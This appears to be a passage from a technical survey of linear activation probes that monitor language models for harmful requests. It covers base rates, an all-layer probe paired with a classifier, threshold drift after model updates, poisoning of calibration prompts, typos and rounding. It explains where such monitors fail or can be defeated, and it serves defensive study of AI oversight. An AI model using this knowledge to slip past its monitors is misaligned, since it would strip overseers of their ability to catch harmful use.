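| 1 in 1,000 | 914 | 6,990 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91 | 7,000 | 1.3% |

When attacks are rare, at least half of a monitor's alarms are correct only if its false-alarm rate is no higher than about the share of prompts that are attacks multiplied by the detection rate. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack and the monitor detects about 90% of attacks, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 0.009%.

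A probe can still help select prompts for closer review when nearly all its alarms are false. In the last row, attacks are about 130 times as common among flagged prompts as in all traffic. With so many false alarms, though, a flag is a poor reason to ban a user.

### Anthropic's probe across all layers

Anthropic also uses a probe to choose what a second classifier should examine. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens for requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe is linear, unlike the ones Google prefers. It joins the activations from every layer into one long vector and projects that vector onto a single direction.

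When the probe read all layers, about 1.4% of about 7,000 attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded, and more succeeded when it read fewer layers. In a model with 46 layers of 4,096 dimensions, a probe on all layers reads about 188,000 numbers per token. More numbers allow a linear probe to cancel more unwanted features, though fewer than 188,000 independent numbers would allow, because each layer largely repeats the one before it.

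The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two changes to the training deal with this:

- **Smoothing:** the training averages the score over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't cause an alarm. If the errors on different tokens were independent, this would reduce their typical size to a quarter.
- **Weighting:** tokens with high scores count most in training. A harmless opening therefore doesn't have to look harmful just because the answer later becomes harmful.

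In the production design, a high probe score sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The two worked well together partly because their errors were less alike than those of two separate classifiers. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, as would be expected if it partly responds to scientific content instead of harm.

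Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic for a second check, and the complete system would have refused 0.05%. In a million requests, that is about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If 100 of the million requests were real attacks, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

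Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the complete system and found one serious vulnerability, but no single method that worked on all eight target questions. This is the strongest practical evidence here for a linear reader, though it applies to the probe and classifier together. The 1.4% figure comes from recorded attacks of at most 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the probe would work on inputs as long as Google's.

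### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

A company that updates its model may keep the old probe and threshold. AUROC is a poor check on whether they still work, because it ignores the threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking, and so the AUROC, stays the same, but more ordinary prompts cross the threshold. For normally distributed scores, a rise of 1.3 standard deviations increases a false-alarm rate from 1% to about 15%.

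In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on public models to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then updated the model. When Mistral-7B went from its base version to its chat version, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058.

Missing harmful prompts is more dangerous than raising false alarms. After an update from one chat version of Mistral-7B to the next, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Across 18 tests of 16 updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in the Mistral test. The AUROC did not move by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

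These changes can resemble cross-talk from a feature that is now present on every input. In one safety fine-tune of Mistral-7B, the average activation for harmless prompts moved almost perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine 0.04), but it moved so far that even this small overlap could change the probe's scores. At the worst layer, the false-alarm rate reached 21 times its target.

Shire and Kim corrected the false-alarm rate by scoring 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought the rate to within about 2% of its target in the nine tests of the first group of updates. The stored prompts need protection from tampering. A threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate flags ten of the 1,000 prompts. If an attacker replaces ten with harmful prompts that score above all the others, the new threshold will be above the score of every remaining harmless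 prompt, and detection falls to between 0.6% and 1.7%.

A probe can also be trained without using the model's own coordinates. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by the angles between its activation and those of a few hundred reference texts. The same texts can be run through any model, so a probe trained on these angles can move to another model without new labels. On average, such probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC, and they degraded less than ordinary probes after model updates. But some transfers failed badly, and a probe that still ranks inputs well may need a new threshold. Computing the angles is nonlinear, so the method is not a purely linear readout of the activations.

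### Typos and rounding errors

Even when the model stays the same, ordinary typing mistakes can make a probe miss more malicious requests. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested a linear probe that read Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the end of each message. Each message was given about three small errors, such as a wrong letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. Resetting the threshold couldn't fully repair this loss, unlike the shift after a model update.

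Here too, the input changes but its label stays the same. A judge model rated about 95% of the edited messages as keeping their meaning, so changes in intent explain little of the loss. Training on messages with typos reduced the loss to 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that the lack of typos in the original probe's training data was only part of the problem.

The effect of a typo depended heavily on its location. A typo rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees, but the effect fell below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens. Averaging over the last 16 tokens cut the loss in detection to 0.9 points. Adding a short fixed text after the message and reading the activation there cut the loss to 0.6 points. When typos affected every second word, averaging helped less, and detection fell by 4.5 points.

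New kinds of data hurt probe performance more than typos did. When David and colleagues left one of their 29 datasets out of training and tested on it, with no typos added, the AUROC for five types of probe dropped from about 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92.

Rounding errors, by contrast, have little effect on probe accuracy. A model's activations change slightly when a server processes more requests together or stores numbers with fewer digits. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three models and tested them under other settings. In 1,392 such tests on activations from the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and 0.076% of individual decisions changed.

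The earlier measurements on Llama and Qwen showed that probe weights can amplify noise, but the noise changed activations by only about 1% of their length or less. The changes also tended to be largest in directions where activations already vary a lot, which a trained probe can take into account.

Rounding matters more once the model starts writing, because it can change a close choice between two words and, with it, the rest of the answer. In a common low-precision format, changing the number of requests processed together made two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Where the texts had diverged, 12.9% of the probes' decisions changed, compared with about 0.1% where they still matched. Rerunning a flagged conversation to check an alarm is therefore more reliable with the stored text than with a newly generated answer.
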